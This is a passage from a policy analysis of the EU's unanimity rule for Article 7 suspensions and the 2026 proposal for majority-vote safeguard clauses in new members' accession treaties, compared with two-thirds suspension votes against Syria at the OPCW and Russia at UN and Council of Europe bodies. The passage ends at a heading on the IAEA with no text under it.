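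Of these plans, the Parliament's 2023 version deals best with what went wrong in the Polish and Hungarian cases. It removes the single veto and makes the vote easier for hesitant governments, which would be referring a question to judges rather than condemning a partner themselves. Jankovský similarly argues that the duty to impose measures lets a government tell the target state that it had no choice, which may limit the damage to their relations.

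The plan would still depend on ministers at the start. A six-month limit can make the Council decide, but the Council could still vote no, and the target state could then claim that it had been cleared. If the amended article kept today's formula for Article 7, the Council would need 19 of 26 states to go to the Court. The 20 governments that signed the Dutch declaration against Hungary in May 2025 would have met that requirement with one to spare, assuming they all voted the same way. The 15 governments in or close to the "Rule of Law Friends" in 2022 would have been four short.

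Jankovský would therefore let the Commission and the Parliament apply to the Court as well. A case could then go ahead even if enough states were in breach to form a blocking minority. States that wanted to protect another member could no longer prevent a finding of breach, though they could still argue for a mild penalty.

### The case for keeping unanimity

The best argument for unanimity is still that Article 7 could be misused for political ends, a risk made worse by the vague values in Article 2. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which has no sympathy for what Fidesz and Law and Justice did, calls the list of values too general and malleable to serve as a test. It points out that some EU countries have no constitutional court, so weakening one cannot automatically count as an attack on democracy.

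The Parliament would address this by giving the decision to judges. That makes a purely political verdict less likely, but the Court would have to judge a whole system of government against the same vague list. The foundation suggests narrowing the test so that the EU acts only when a government is removing the current opposition's realistic chance of winning power. This would exclude many of the complaints in the Hungarian case, but it would give a majority much less room for abuse. Narrowing the test looks like the better protection because it would help an accused state whether or not it had an ally.

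Another argument for unanimity is that, on purely national matters, a government may accept a judgment if all its peers agree, but reject one that only most of them support. The Parliament's 2025 resolution acknowledges that unanimity exists to ensure that every member's legitimate concerns are addressed. But the rule protects the target state only through other governments, whose concerns may have nothing to do with the case. A four-fifths rule would still let six governments block a finding they thought unfair.

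Defenders of the rule can also argue that suspension over the objections of several members would do more harm than good. It could deepen distrust between governments and give the target state's leaders a grievance to campaign on. The foundation warns that intervention from Brussels can hinder a country's own opposition, and voters removed the government in both Poland and Hungary. These are good reasons to suspend a member rarely, but weaker reasons to let one government block a suspension, since that government may be thinking of its own interests rather than the Polish or Hungarian opposition. Doing nothing also does harm, because the other members have to keep recognising the judgments of courts they no longer trust.

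### Why the rule is hard to remove

Under Article 48 TEU, every member government must agree to an amendment to Article 7, and every member state must then ratify it. The target state has no vote on a breach finding against itself, but it can veto any change to how the EU makes such findings. A government with doubts also cannot let an amendment through by abstaining, because its country would still have to ratify it. Changing the unanimity rule is therefore harder than meeting it. If member states could amend Article 7 over the doubts of every possible target, they could probably have used it as it stands.

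The present targets and their protectors would lose most from a lower threshold, but other governments also have reason to refuse one. Any government that thinks it might be accused one day would give up some protection, as would one that expects to trade help with an ally. The Heinrich Böll Foundation thought that amending the treaties to create financial penalties was not feasible because some states were so ready to use their vetoes.

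The treaties' *passerelle*, or footbridge clause, is a shortcut for replacing unanimity with majority voting, but it does not apply to Article 7. Andrew Duff, a former British member of the European Parliament, explains in Verfassungsblog's *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (2026) that Article 353 TFEU exempts four provisions from the clause, including Article 354, and that the negotiators added this exemption largely to placate the United Kingdom. Using the clause also requires unanimity. The Commission proposed using it for foreign policy, tax and other subjects in 2018 and 2019, but by its own account the proposals had no result.

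Duff would delete Article 353 and let four fifths of the members, representing two thirds of the EU's population, use the *passerelle*. He expects this to make it easier to penalise a member. But his draft, like the present clause, covers only Council decisions under the TFEU or the foreign policy part of the TEU. The European Council makes the breach finding under a different part of the TEU, so that finding would still need unanimity. Every member state would also have to ratify his amendments before they took effect.

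A change of government can create an opportunity for reform. By the end of 2026 neither Law and Justice nor Fidesz was in power, but Fico still was. Duff wrote in September 2026 that national leaders had not dared to begin institutional reform. Governments chose unanimity in 1996, when there was no target to protect, so member states might choose it again even if no target remained.

Existing members have much more leverage over a country that has not yet joined, because it needs their consent to enter and has no veto. The plan that emerged in 2026 therefore left Article 7 unchanged and would write suspension by majority vote into the accession treaties of new members.

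## The 2026 plan to let a majority suspend new EU members

A country that joins the EU signs an accession treaty, which every existing member must ratify. The treaty can contain a safeguard clause that lets the EU limit the new member's rights under stated conditions. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a clause that would let a majority of governments suspend a new member's voting rights. A single friendly government could then no longer protect it, as Poland and later Slovakia had protected Hungary.

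Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented this as normal practice. Portal Analitika's *Fon der Lajen o zaštitnim mehanizmima* (2026) reports her saying on 1 October that earlier accessions had included safeguards and that future ones would too. The EU had used such clauses before, but they did not mention voting rights.

### Croatia's clauses and their limits

Croatia, the newest EU member, joined in 2013 under terms that included three safeguard clauses. *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (Subotić, 2026) compares them with the clauses for the countries that joined in 2004 and 2007. The general economic clause was for sectors or regions that had trouble adjusting, in both old and new members. The other two concerned promises Croatia had made during its negotiations. The internal market clause applied if Croatia broke such a promise and caused a serious breach in the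 working of the single market, or an imminent risk of one. It covered fields including energy, transport and food safety. The third clause covered justice and home affairs.

The Commission could activate the last two clauses on its own initiative or at a member state's reasoned request. It had to consult the other governments before acting on justice. Governments had no vote under either clause, so they could not have shielded each other by promising votes.

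Subotić finds two weaknesses in the clauses. The Commission could activate them only within three years of accession, although any measures it took could last until the newcomer had fixed the problem. The accession terms also never specified the measures, so a government could not know what it risked. The clauses were also narrow in scope, because existing members worried more about the single market than about democracy when they first wrote them for the 2004 enlargement. A government could do a lot of damage to its constitutional court without disturbing trade.

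Poland and Hungary joined in May 2004 under clauses of this kind. The three-year period ended in 2007, when Viktor Orbán was still in opposition, and a decade before Law and Justice passed its main court laws.

Croatia also accepted much more exact obligations. It had to privatise several large shipyards, cut their capacity and give them no new rescue aid for at least ten years afterwards. If it broke these terms, the Commission could order it to recover the aid with compound interest. A named steel company had to repay earlier state aid on similar terms. In these cases both sides knew what counted as a breach and what would follow, which is much harder to arrange for judicial independence.

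### The June paper

The idea of restricting new members was several years old by 2026. The Staged Accession Model, a reform plan that Subotić helped write, proposed limits on new members' vetoes in 2021 and added safeguard clauses in 2023. Marta Kos, now the commissioner for enlargement, promised the Parliament safeguards against backsliding before she took office in 2024. A year later the Commission wrote that future accession treaties would need stronger safeguards.

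In June 2026 Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg put forward a joint paper proposing limited rights for future members during a transition period after joining, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Nemačka, Francuska i države Beneluksa predlažu ograničeno pravo glasa za nove članice*. They also proposed a "non-regression clause", a promise not to retreat on European values and the rule of law. Breaking that promise could automatically trigger financial sanctions, court proceedings or new safeguard measures, according to Alfapress' *EU prepares for enlargement, analysis by REL*. The five countries also suggested making membership of the European Public Prosecutor's Office a political condition of entry.

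The paper combined a transition period of limited votes, which would restrict every newcomer however well it behaved, with a non-regression clause, which would penalise only newcomers that regressed. After the Hungarian case, an automatic penalty is attractive because governments would not vote on it and so could not veto it. But someone would still have to decide whether a country had regressed, and the argument would then be about that decision.

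France, Germany and the Netherlands were motivated by the fear that a new member might change its government and then block EU policies, as Hungary had under Orbán, according to European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026), which cites Politico. Some of them also had voters to persuade. Subotić cites a survey from late 2025 in which 52% of EU citizens supported further enlargement, but majorities in Germany, France, Austria, Czechia and Belgium opposed it. France can ratify an accession treaty only by referendum or with three fifths of its parliament, so a clause that reassures French voters may decide whether a candidate gets in.

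Kos supported stronger safeguards but was less specific about votes. According to UNN's *The European Commission confirmed that the right of veto for new EU*, she said Montenegro's treaty would be the first of "a new generation of accession treaties". The aim was to ensure that new members still followed the rules 5, 10 or 15 years after joining. The Kyiv Post's account was much more drastic: newcomers would effectively lose their national vetoes for a probation period of more than 15 years.

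### The communication of 6 October

The Commission moved away from general limits on the veto. The day before it published its plan, it told Montenegro's Television Vijesti that it wanted to protect the full equality of member states and so would not restrict the country's veto (Portal Analitika, *Evropska komisija neće uvoditi ograničenja na pravo veta Crnoj Gori*, 2026).

The plan appeared on 6 October in a communication, or policy paper, called "Preparing for a wider Union". The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026) noted that it was not legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) summarised its proposals on backsliding. The Commission wanted more time to activate the older kind of clause, on the single market and on justice and home affairs. For the most serious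 cases, it wanted a new "institutional safeguard" that could remove a member's vote in the Council.

So a newcomer would enter with all its votes and would lose them only if it broke its commitments. This is considerably better for the candidates than the transition period in the June paper. It also addresses the existing members' main worry more directly, because they fear newcomers that break their promises.

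The Commission concluded that the EU could take in more members under its present treaties and new accession treaties, so it did not have to try to rewrite Article 7. An accession treaty is formally just as easy to block, because it also needs every government's agreement, but current members give up less by agreeing to one. A prime minister such as Robert Fico would lose some of Slovakia's protection if Article 7 changed, but none if the new rule applied only to Montenegro. Montenegro has to weigh accepting the rule against staying outside the EU.

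### From draft texts to a near-agreement

The governments began talks in late October, with Montenegro first in line, Euronews' *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards for newcomers* (2026) reported. They focused on whether the Commission's proposal was a "credible basis" for a clause, given how little time Montenegro's negotiations left, according to The New Union Post's *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (2026). They also discussed a period shorter than the 15 years in the Commission's plan. By then the Commission had put draft legal texts into a non-paper, an informal EU document that commits nobody, which The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026) described on 30 October.

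On 6 November, Montenegro provisionally closed two more chapters of its accession negotiations, on the free movement of goods and on food safety, according to the European Commission's *EU and Montenegro close accession negotiations on free movement of goods* (2026). On 7 December, Euronews' *EU nears deal on 'anti-Orbán' safeguards for future members* (2026) reported that the governments were close to a deal on the clause and that Montenegro's treaty was to set the precedent.

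### The clause beside Article 7

The final wording will depend on the treaty that the governments sign, but the plan's main elements already differ from Article 7 on almost every point.

| Element | Article 7 | Institutional safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States covered | All members | New members |
| Trigger | Serious and persistent breach of EU values | Serious breach of EU values or of sincere cooperation |
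| Vote | Unanimous breach finding, then a qualified majority | A majority, with much lower thresholds than Article 7 |
| Rights at stake | "Certain" rights, including the Council vote | Council vote and EU funds |
| Time limit | None | 15 years in the Commission's plan |
| Court control | Procedure only, at the target state's request | Ordinary review, unless the accession treaty narrows it |

According to *Wider Always Meant Unequal* (Díez Sánchez, 2026), the plan would let a majority suspend a new member for a breach that is not persistent, which Article 7 does not allow. A breach of the duty of sincere cooperation could also lead to suspension. Lawyers had struggled to use that duty against Hungary's vetoes, but it would be far more powerful as a ground for suspension.

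It would also be easier to abuse. The Commission promised to leave Montenegro's veto alone, but a country that can lose its vote for disloyalty may hesitate to use its veto even when it has a good reason. The risk depends largely on whether the treaty distinguishes honest objections from blackmail. A government that votes against sanctions because they would ruin one of its industries should not have to fear losing its vote.

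Under Croatia's terms the Commission decided whether to act, but under the new plan the member states would decide, so alliances and favours between governments could again influence the decision. The choice of proposer can also change the majority required. If the clause follows the EU's general rules on qualified majorities, the Council needs 55% of the participating states on a Commission proposal and 72% otherwise, with the usual population test in both cases.

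Article 354 TFEU removes the target state's vote only in Article 7 cases, so the accession treaty has to do the same for its own suspension procedure. If Montenegro joined as the 28th member and became the target, 27 states would vote. Fifteen would be enough to suspend it on a proposal from the Commission, and 20 without one. Leaving the target's vote in place would do little harm under majority voting, because one vote in 28 rarely blocks a majority, but under unanimity it would let the target veto its own suspension.

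The main novelty in the clause is the loss of Council votes. The Council already withheld funds from Hungary in 2022 under a regulation that requires a link to the EU budget, so including funds in the clause would mainly widen the grounds for withholding them.

The rule for ending a suspension matters almost as much as the rule for starting one. Under Article 7, a qualified majority of ministers can lift the measures. If the new clause used the same rule with a 72% threshold, eight opposed states could keep a reformed country without a vote. Croatia's terms gave it more protection, because they required the Commission to keep measures no longer than strictly necessary and to lift them once Croatia had met the commitment. A suspension that lapsed unless ministers renewed it would protect a new member even better, because its opponents would need a qualified majority for each renewal.

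A newcomer might have stronger court protection than an older member. The limits that Article 269 TFEU sets on the Court of Justice apply only to decisions under Article 7, so they would not cover a suspension under an accession treaty. Unless the treaty set its own limits, Montenegro could ask the Court whether the Council had its facts right and had applied the trigger correctly. Governments that want a quick and certain penalty have a reason to add such limits, which would remove the newcomer's legal protection as well as its political protection.

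### What 15 years would have covered

Accounts of the 15-year period differ. Palokaj (2026), in *EU uvodi stroga pravila za nove članice kako bi spriječili ‘trojanske konje‘*, describes it as the longest a country could lose its vote. But Kos spoke in June of new members following the rules up to 15 years after joining, and the Kyiv Post wrote of a "probation period". Both suggest a window after accession during which the EU can act. Croatia had a three-year window of this kind.

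The two readings would produce very different clauses. A country that could lose its vote for up to 15 years might go without it for three or four more parliamentary terms because of one government's conduct, unless ministers lifted the measure early. Orbán governed for 16 consecutive years and Law and Justice for eight, so a 15-year limit would seldom free a government that was still in breach and would mostly affect later governments.

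If the 15 years are a window, it would have closed in May 2019 for Poland and Hungary, which joined in May 2004. Both cases were opened before then. The Commission opened the Polish case 13 years and seven months after accession, and the Parliament opened the Hungarian one after 14 years and four months. But the Council held its first hearing on Hungary in September 2019, four months after the window would have closed.

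A ten-year window would have closed in May 2014, covering Orbán's first four years back in office but missing Law and Justice. A five-year window would have missed both. Governments that shorten the period to make it fairer to Montenegro therefore give up much of what they want from it, at least if future backsliding takes as long to appear as it did in Poland.

With a long window, a child born in Montenegro on the day of accession would be in secondary school before the country had the same protection as its neighbours. The end date also gives a government with authoritarian plans a reason to wait until the window closes before acting on them.

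### Equality and the meaning of "adjustment"

Three days after the Commission published its plan, the legal scholar Spieker (2026) criticized it on Verfassungsblog in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*. He calls the institutional safeguard an Article 7 procedure for new members, "but at a discount", and objects that it has a much broader scope and much lower thresholds than the original. He argues that it conflicts with the equality of member states and with the equality of EU citizens that underlies it.

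He also doubts that an accession treaty can contain such a clause. Article 49 TEU lets the existing members and the applicant agree on the conditions of admission and on the "adjustments" to the EU treaties that admission entails. Some changes clearly qualify, such as giving the new member seats in the Parliament and adding it to the treaties' list of members. It is much harder to argue that Montenegro's entry requires a new way of suspending voting rights, because the EU could admit Montenegro without one. If the clause goes beyond an adjustment, the governments would be changing the constitutional rules without using the amendment procedure in Article 48.

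On the form of the change, the Commission's defenders can reasonably answer that every member state has to ratify an accession treaty, as it would an amendment, and that the Parliament has to consent to the country's admission. No existing member could have the change forced on it. Article 49 also refers to "conditions of admission" as well as adjustments, and a promise to keep to democratic standards, backed by a penalty, sounds like a condition. But conditions usually apply before entry or for a short time after it, and this one would last 15 years.

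Díez Sánchez replied to Spieker on the same site three days later. She argues that the Commission's plan would not create a fundamentally new legal situation, because enlargement has always produced lasting inequalities between older and newer members. Some remain today, and the Court of Justice has endorsed some.

The EU has admitted members on unequal terms before. After the 2004 enlargement, older members could keep workers from the new ones out of their labour markets for up to seven years. Bulgaria and Romania joined under a monitoring system that applied only to them, and Croatia had special terms for its shipyards. Subotić takes the Croatian terms as proof that EU law tolerates temporary distinctions and treats the equality of members as essential but flexible.

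These precedents only partly support the clause. They restricted what a newcomer's workers and companies could do, or put its courts under observation, but its government kept a full vote in the Council. A government needs that vote to bargain over its other disadvantages. Spieker's point about citizens also applies most strongly to the loss of the vote. People in a suspended state would still elect members of the European Parliament, but their government would have no say on laws that bind them. Article 7 can have the same effect on people in any member state, but under the new plan 15 or 20 governments could vote to take away Montenegrins' voice in the Council, while Slovaks could lose theirs only if no other leader objected.

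Díez Sánchez argues persuasively that unequal treatment alone does not make the clause unlawful. But that does not answer Spieker's objection to the lower threshold, because the safeguard removes a protection against political verdicts that the governments of 1996 thought every member needed. It is hard to say why a majority is good enough for judging Montenegro but too dangerous for judging Hungary. The difference comes from bargaining power, since Hungary can refuse the new rule and Montenegro can do so only by staying out of the EU. The arrangement may still be the best bargain either side can get.

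### Montenegro's position

Montenegro has asked for objective criteria, so that a suspension would depend on its actions rather than on other governments' feelings about it. In November, the Balkans in Europe Policy Advisory Group (BiEPAG), a network of policy researchers, wrote in *Fair Safeguards for Montenegro’s EU Accession Treaty* (2026) that member states need credible assurance that reforms will last, and that Montenegro needs a clause that strengthens those reforms without creating "a prolonged second-tier form of membership".

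Objective criteria would reduce the risk of misuse. A treaty could, for instance, allow suspension only if the country had ignored a Court of Justice judgment for a set time, or had repealed particular laws named in the treaty. Ministers would then have less room to punish a new member over an unrelated dispute, and a government could foresee when it risked suspension.

But lists of this kind have gaps, and a determined government will look for them. Poland defended its purge of the Supreme Court as an ordinary change to the retirement age, which negotiators in 2004 would probably not have thought to list. Requiring a court judgment handles such cases better, because judges can consider a law's effects as well as its wording. Waiting for a judgment would add a year or more to the procedure, but that would matter far less with a 15-year window than with a five-year one.

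Whether the clause makes a country a second-class member depends partly on which other new members get it. In July the Commission was already trying to keep Montenegro from becoming the only test case for the new conditions, according to CeSPI's *The European Commission is preparing new proposals to reform the enlargement process* (2026). It also planned indicative roadmaps for Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, provided they kept up their reforms. However, Kos had said that the EU would discuss each country separately when its treaty was due. Ukraine is far larger than Montenegro and would matter much more in Council votes, so existing members may ask it for stricter terms, which would make the new members unequal to one another as well as to existing members.

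### Whether two new members could protect each other

Two newcomers could still promise to vote for each other, but the promise would protect them much less than Orbán's protected Poland. Suppose Montenegro and Albania have both joined, and Montenegro is the target. Of the 28 states voting, 21 would have to agree under the 72% rule and 16 under the 55% rule. To block a suspension, Albania would need seven allies under the 72% rule and 12 under the 55% rule, or fewer if their populations were large enough to block it.

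A wider pact would not help much either. If Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine had all joined and three of them stood by the fourth, they would need six more states to block a suspension under the 72% rule, or 11 more under the 55% rule. States with 35% of the population can also block a decision, but the three together would fall far short of that.

The clause also weakens the protection that came from governments' fear of setting a precedent. That fear held some of them back from acting against Poland and Hungary, but existing members such as Germany, Bulgaria and Slovakia need not fear a precedent under a clause that can never apply to them. Only the other new members would, and there would be few of them. The older members could also be too quick to suspend a newcomer, since they would be setting a standard that they did not have to meet.

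A new member with allies among the older members could still avoid suspension. The eight governments that seemed unlikely to support a finding against Poland in 2018 could have blocked a decision under the 72% rule but not under the 55% rule, assuming everyone else voted in favour. If governments want the clause to work even against an alliance of that size, they should either have the Commission propose the suspension, so that the 55% rule applies, or write that threshold into the treaty.

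The plan would not apply to existing members. Hungary, Poland and Slovakia would remain subject to Article 7, and each new member could veto a breach finding against any of them. Adding four members would raise the number of governments able to veto a finding against any one state from 26 to 30.

Montenegro could therefore protect Slovakia completely, while Slovakia would have only one vote among many to protect Montenegro. Slovakia could repay Montenegro in other ways, for example by using its own veto in a budget negotiation. Even suspending Montenegro might not end such a bargain. The Commission proposed suspending votes in the Council, where ministers vote, but national leaders decide in the European Council whether a member has breached the EU's values. Unless the accession treaty covers both bodies, a new member that had lost its Council vote for breaching those values could still veto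 a finding against another member.

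## Suspensions that passed under two-thirds rules: Syria and Russia

Some international organisations let two thirds of their members suspend another. In 2021 and 2022, governments used such rules against Syria at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and against Russia at the UN Human Rights Council and the Council of Europe. Each time, at least one ally of the suspended state voted no. Under the unanimity rule for an EU breach finding, a single no vote would have prevented the suspension.

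### How investigators came to name the Syrian air force

The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons and requires members to declare and destroy any they have. Its 193 members meet every year in the Conference of the States Parties. The Executive Council has 41 elected members. A Director-General heads the staff of inspectors.

Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, during its civil war, and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021), an analysis of the later suspension vote, reports that Syrian forces carried out more than 300 chemical attacks between 2014 and 2018, most of them with chlorine. At first the OPCW's inspectors could confirm an attack but had no mandate to name the attacker. A joint team with the United Nations had that mandate from 2015, and it usually blamed the Syrian military. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's main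 backer, vetoed the team's renewal in the UN Security Council after the team blamed Syrian forces for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

Syria's opponents took the question to the OPCW, which had a different voting rule and where Russia had no veto. In June 2018 the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to give the organisation its own Investigation and Identification Team.

The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin bombs on two days and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder through the hospital roof on another. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the suspension decision, gives the number of people affected as at least 106. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.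 But the governments that later voted had a finding about specific aircraft and dates, which left much less to political judgement than the broad values in Article 2 TEU do.

### The 90-day deadline

Under Article XII(2) of the convention, the Conference can suspend a member only after the Executive Council has asked the state to correct a breach within a set time and the state has failed to do so. The Conference then acts on the Executive Council's recommendation.

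On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its 2013 declaration. It also decided in advance that it would recommend action to the Conference if the Director-General reported that Syria had not complied. Syria's allies therefore had no second chance to block the recommendation after the deadline.

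This was the closest vote in the case. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) gives the result as 29 to 3 with 9 abstentions, and SpaceWar names the three opponents as Russia, China and Iran. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members, which is 28 of 41. An abstention therefore had the same effect as a vote against, as it does for an EU risk finding. If two of the supporters had abstained, the Council would have issued no ultimatum and no recommendation.

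The Director-General reported on 14 October 2020 that Syria had completed none of the three measures. Syria had always denied using chemical weapons, and The Trench points out that complying would therefore have meant admitting to major lies.

### The vote of 21 April 2021

France submitted the draft decision with the support of 46 delegations. Under the convention, members should seek consensus first, and any vote is delayed by 24 hours for a last attempt. According to AP's *States suspend Syria's OPCW rights over chemical attacks*, diplomats tried and failed to reach consensus, and the Conference then voted.

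The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records 87 votes for, 15 against and 34 abstentions. The Conference needs two thirds of members "present and voting", and abstentions don't count as voting. The decision received 85% of the counted votes, and 68 votes would have been enough.

If abstentions had counted, the 87 votes would have been 64% of those cast, four votes short of two thirds. They were only 45% of the OPCW's membership, because 57 states were absent or had not registered. Under a rule like the one for a risk finding, which requires four fifths of all members except the target state, France would have needed 154 votes. The OPCW's treatment of abstentions and absences mattered at least as much as its two-thirds threshold.

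Abstaining also let hesitant governments avoid taking a side. The Trench compared the vote with the 2018 vote that created the investigation team. Eight states that had voted no in 2018, including India and South Africa, now abstained, two others switched from no to yes, and none switched from yes to no. It also found majority support for the suspension in all five regional groups, but this is true only if abstentions are ignored, since 11 African states voted yes and 16 abstained.

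Syria was allowed to vote and voted no. Fourteen other states also voted no, including Russia, China, Iran, Belarus and Pakistan. Under a unanimity rule, any one of those 14 could have protected Syria.

Russia later complained in the UN Security Council that Western states had broken the longstanding practice of deciding by consensus, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. The convention expressly allows a vote when consensus fails, so the complaint was about custom. Breaking that custom still carries a risk. The Trench warns that if such votes come to look like contests between West and East, states in the Global South may stop taking sides, which would make the results less legitimate.

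### What Syria lost, and how it behaved afterwards

Syria lost the right to vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold any office in the organisation. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) notes that this was the first suspension since the OPCW began work in 1997. Syria kept all its obligations and its membership, which the convention does not allow the OPCW to take away. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* (Abdulghany, 2026).

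The suspension did not bring Syria into compliance. In November 2023, two and a half years later, the Conference again found that Syria possessed and used chemical weapons and had not declared everything it had. It responded with collective measures, including restrictions on chemical transfers to Syria (OPCW, 2023). L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic". That seems right, because a government fighting for survival had little use for a vote in the Conference. The suspension also came too late to prevent the attacks of 2014 to 2018.

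After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities opened sites and records to inspectors, who found munitions and facilities that the old government had hidden. In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to include them.

On 9 July 2026, six years after the ultimatum, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar proposed the decision with 66 co-sponsors, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall, Taha reports in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

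The 2021 decision promised to restore Syria's rights once the Director-General had reported that all three measures were complete. Syria had not met this condition, so in November 2025 the Conference let the Executive Council decide on reinstatement "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). Abdulghany writes that 19 of the 26 issues the inspectors had raised were still open in late June 2026.

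Syria's case closely resembles Poland's in 2024. In both, a new government cooperated, and the other members ended the case before the work was finished. A strict condition for restoring rights protects against a premature return, but in Syria it would have kept punishing the new government for what its predecessor had hidden. The work has continued since, and inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

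### Russia at the UN Human Rights Council

The UN General Assembly, which includes all UN members, elects the 47 states on the Human Rights Council. Resolution 60/251, which created the Council in 2006, lets the Assembly suspend a Council member that commits "gross and systematic violations of human rights". Suspension requires two thirds of those present and voting, not counting abstentions. Before Russia's case, the Assembly had used this power once, against Libya in 2011, when no state asked for a vote.

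On 7 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly suspended Russia by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the majority was 79%, and 78 votes would have been enough. Syria voted against the suspension, as did China, Iran, Belarus and Cuba. Russia had voted against Syria's suspension at the OPCW a year earlier. Russia and Syria had each tried to shield the other, as Hungary and Poland had promised to do, but both suspensions passed.

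Many governments were more willing to condemn Russia than to suspend it. On 2 March, 141 states voted for a resolution deploring the invasion and five voted against. Five weeks later, 93 voted to suspend Russia and 24 voted against. This may be partly because Russia had warned governments that it would treat even an abstention as an unfriendly gesture, according to Reuters. Support among the 20 EU governments that signed the 2025 declaration against Hungary might also have shrunk in a vote to suspend Hungary's rights.

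Russia announced the same day that it was leaving the Human Rights Council, with more than a year and a half left in its term. It ran for election again in October 2023 and lost, though 83 states voted for it in a secret ballot.

### Russia at the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and it had 47 members in early 2022. Article 8 of its statute allows its Committee of Ministers, which represents every member government, to suspend a state's rights of representation for seriously violating the organisation's principles. The Committee can then ask the state to withdraw and, if it refuses, end its membership. Under Article 20(d), these decisions require two thirds of the votes cast, and the yes votes must also come from a majority of all members. Abstentions do not count as votes cast.

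The Committee suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, one day after the invasion began. According to press reports, 42 states voted in favour, Armenia and Russia voted against, and Turkey abstained. This is the nearest parallel to the EU cases, because Armenia alone could have blocked the suspension if the statute had required unanimity among all members except Russia.

On 15 March Russia gave notice that it was withdrawing, which would have left it a member until the end of the year. The Committee ended its membership the next day. Six months later Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the exclusion also hurt people in Russia, who could no longer take new abuses to the European Court of Human Rights.

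| Vote | Majority required | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents other than the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syria, OPCW Executive Council, July 2020 | Two thirds of all members | 29 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Syria, OPCW Conference, April 2021 | Two thirds of yes and no votes | 87 | 15 | 34 | 14 |
| Russia, UN General Assembly, April 2022 | Two thirds of yes and no votes | 93 | 24 | 58 | 23 |
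| Russia, Council of Europe, February 2022 | Two thirds of yes and no votes, and a majority of members | 42 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

### Extreme breaches and late votes

Syria had used poison gas and Russia had invaded a neighbour, breaches about as serious as a state can commit. A lower threshold may be enough for suspension when most governments are appalled, but still fail when the dispute is about judges' retirement ages or newspaper ownership. The votes on Syria and Russia therefore do not show that two thirds of EU members would have suspended Poland.

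The rules were also available long before anyone used them successfully. UN and OPCW investigators had blamed Syrian forces for chemical attacks by 2016, five years before Syria's suspension. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Committee of Ministers could have suspended it under the same Article 8 but did not. Instead, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national parliamentarians, took away the Russian delegation's votes. Russia boycotted the Assembly and from 2017 withheld its payments to the organisation, and in 2019 the Assembly gave the votes back. So a two-thirds rule did not remove members' reluctance to quarrel with one another, which also held back EU ministers.

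Russia's departures make it impossible to know whether a longer suspension would have influenced it. Russia gave up little by leaving the Human Rights Council, since it had already lost the rights attached to its seat. An EU member that left would lose access to the single market and EU funds, so its threat to leave would be less credible.

### Suspension under the UN Charter

Suspending a member of the UN itself also requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly, but a single permanent member of the Security Council can prevent that vote. Under Article 5 of the UN Charter, the Assembly may suspend a member's rights only if the Security Council has taken preventive or enforcement action against it and then recommends suspension. Article 6 allows the Assembly to expel a member that has persistently violated the Charter's principles, also only on the Security Council's recommendation.

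Five of the Security Council's 15 members are permanent (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), and any of them can veto such a recommendation. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on these recommendations, so a permanent member can protect itself as well as an ally. Under Article 5 it has two chances to do so, because it can veto either the enforcement action or the recommendation. The Security Council also decides under Article 5 whether to restore a suspended state's rights, so one permanent member could keep a state suspended after it has reformed.

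The UN has never suspended or expelled a member under these articles. It came closest in October 1974, when ten members of the Security Council voted to recommend expelling South Africa over apartheid, but Britain, France and the United States vetoed the proposal. Two weeks later, the General Assembly bypassed the veto. It had already refused to accept the South African delegation's credentials (the papers that prove who represents a state), and its president now ruled that the delegation could not take part. The Assembly upheld the ruling by 91 votes to 22, and South Africa did not return until 1994.

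This workaround avoided three vetoes, but it used a check on paperwork as a penalty and needed only a simple majority. When a veto protects a state completely, its opponents can therefore turn to a procedure that gives it little protection. Russia's suspension from the Human Rights Council did not require a workaround, because that body answers to the Assembly and has its own rule for suspending members.

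### The unused rule at the IAEA

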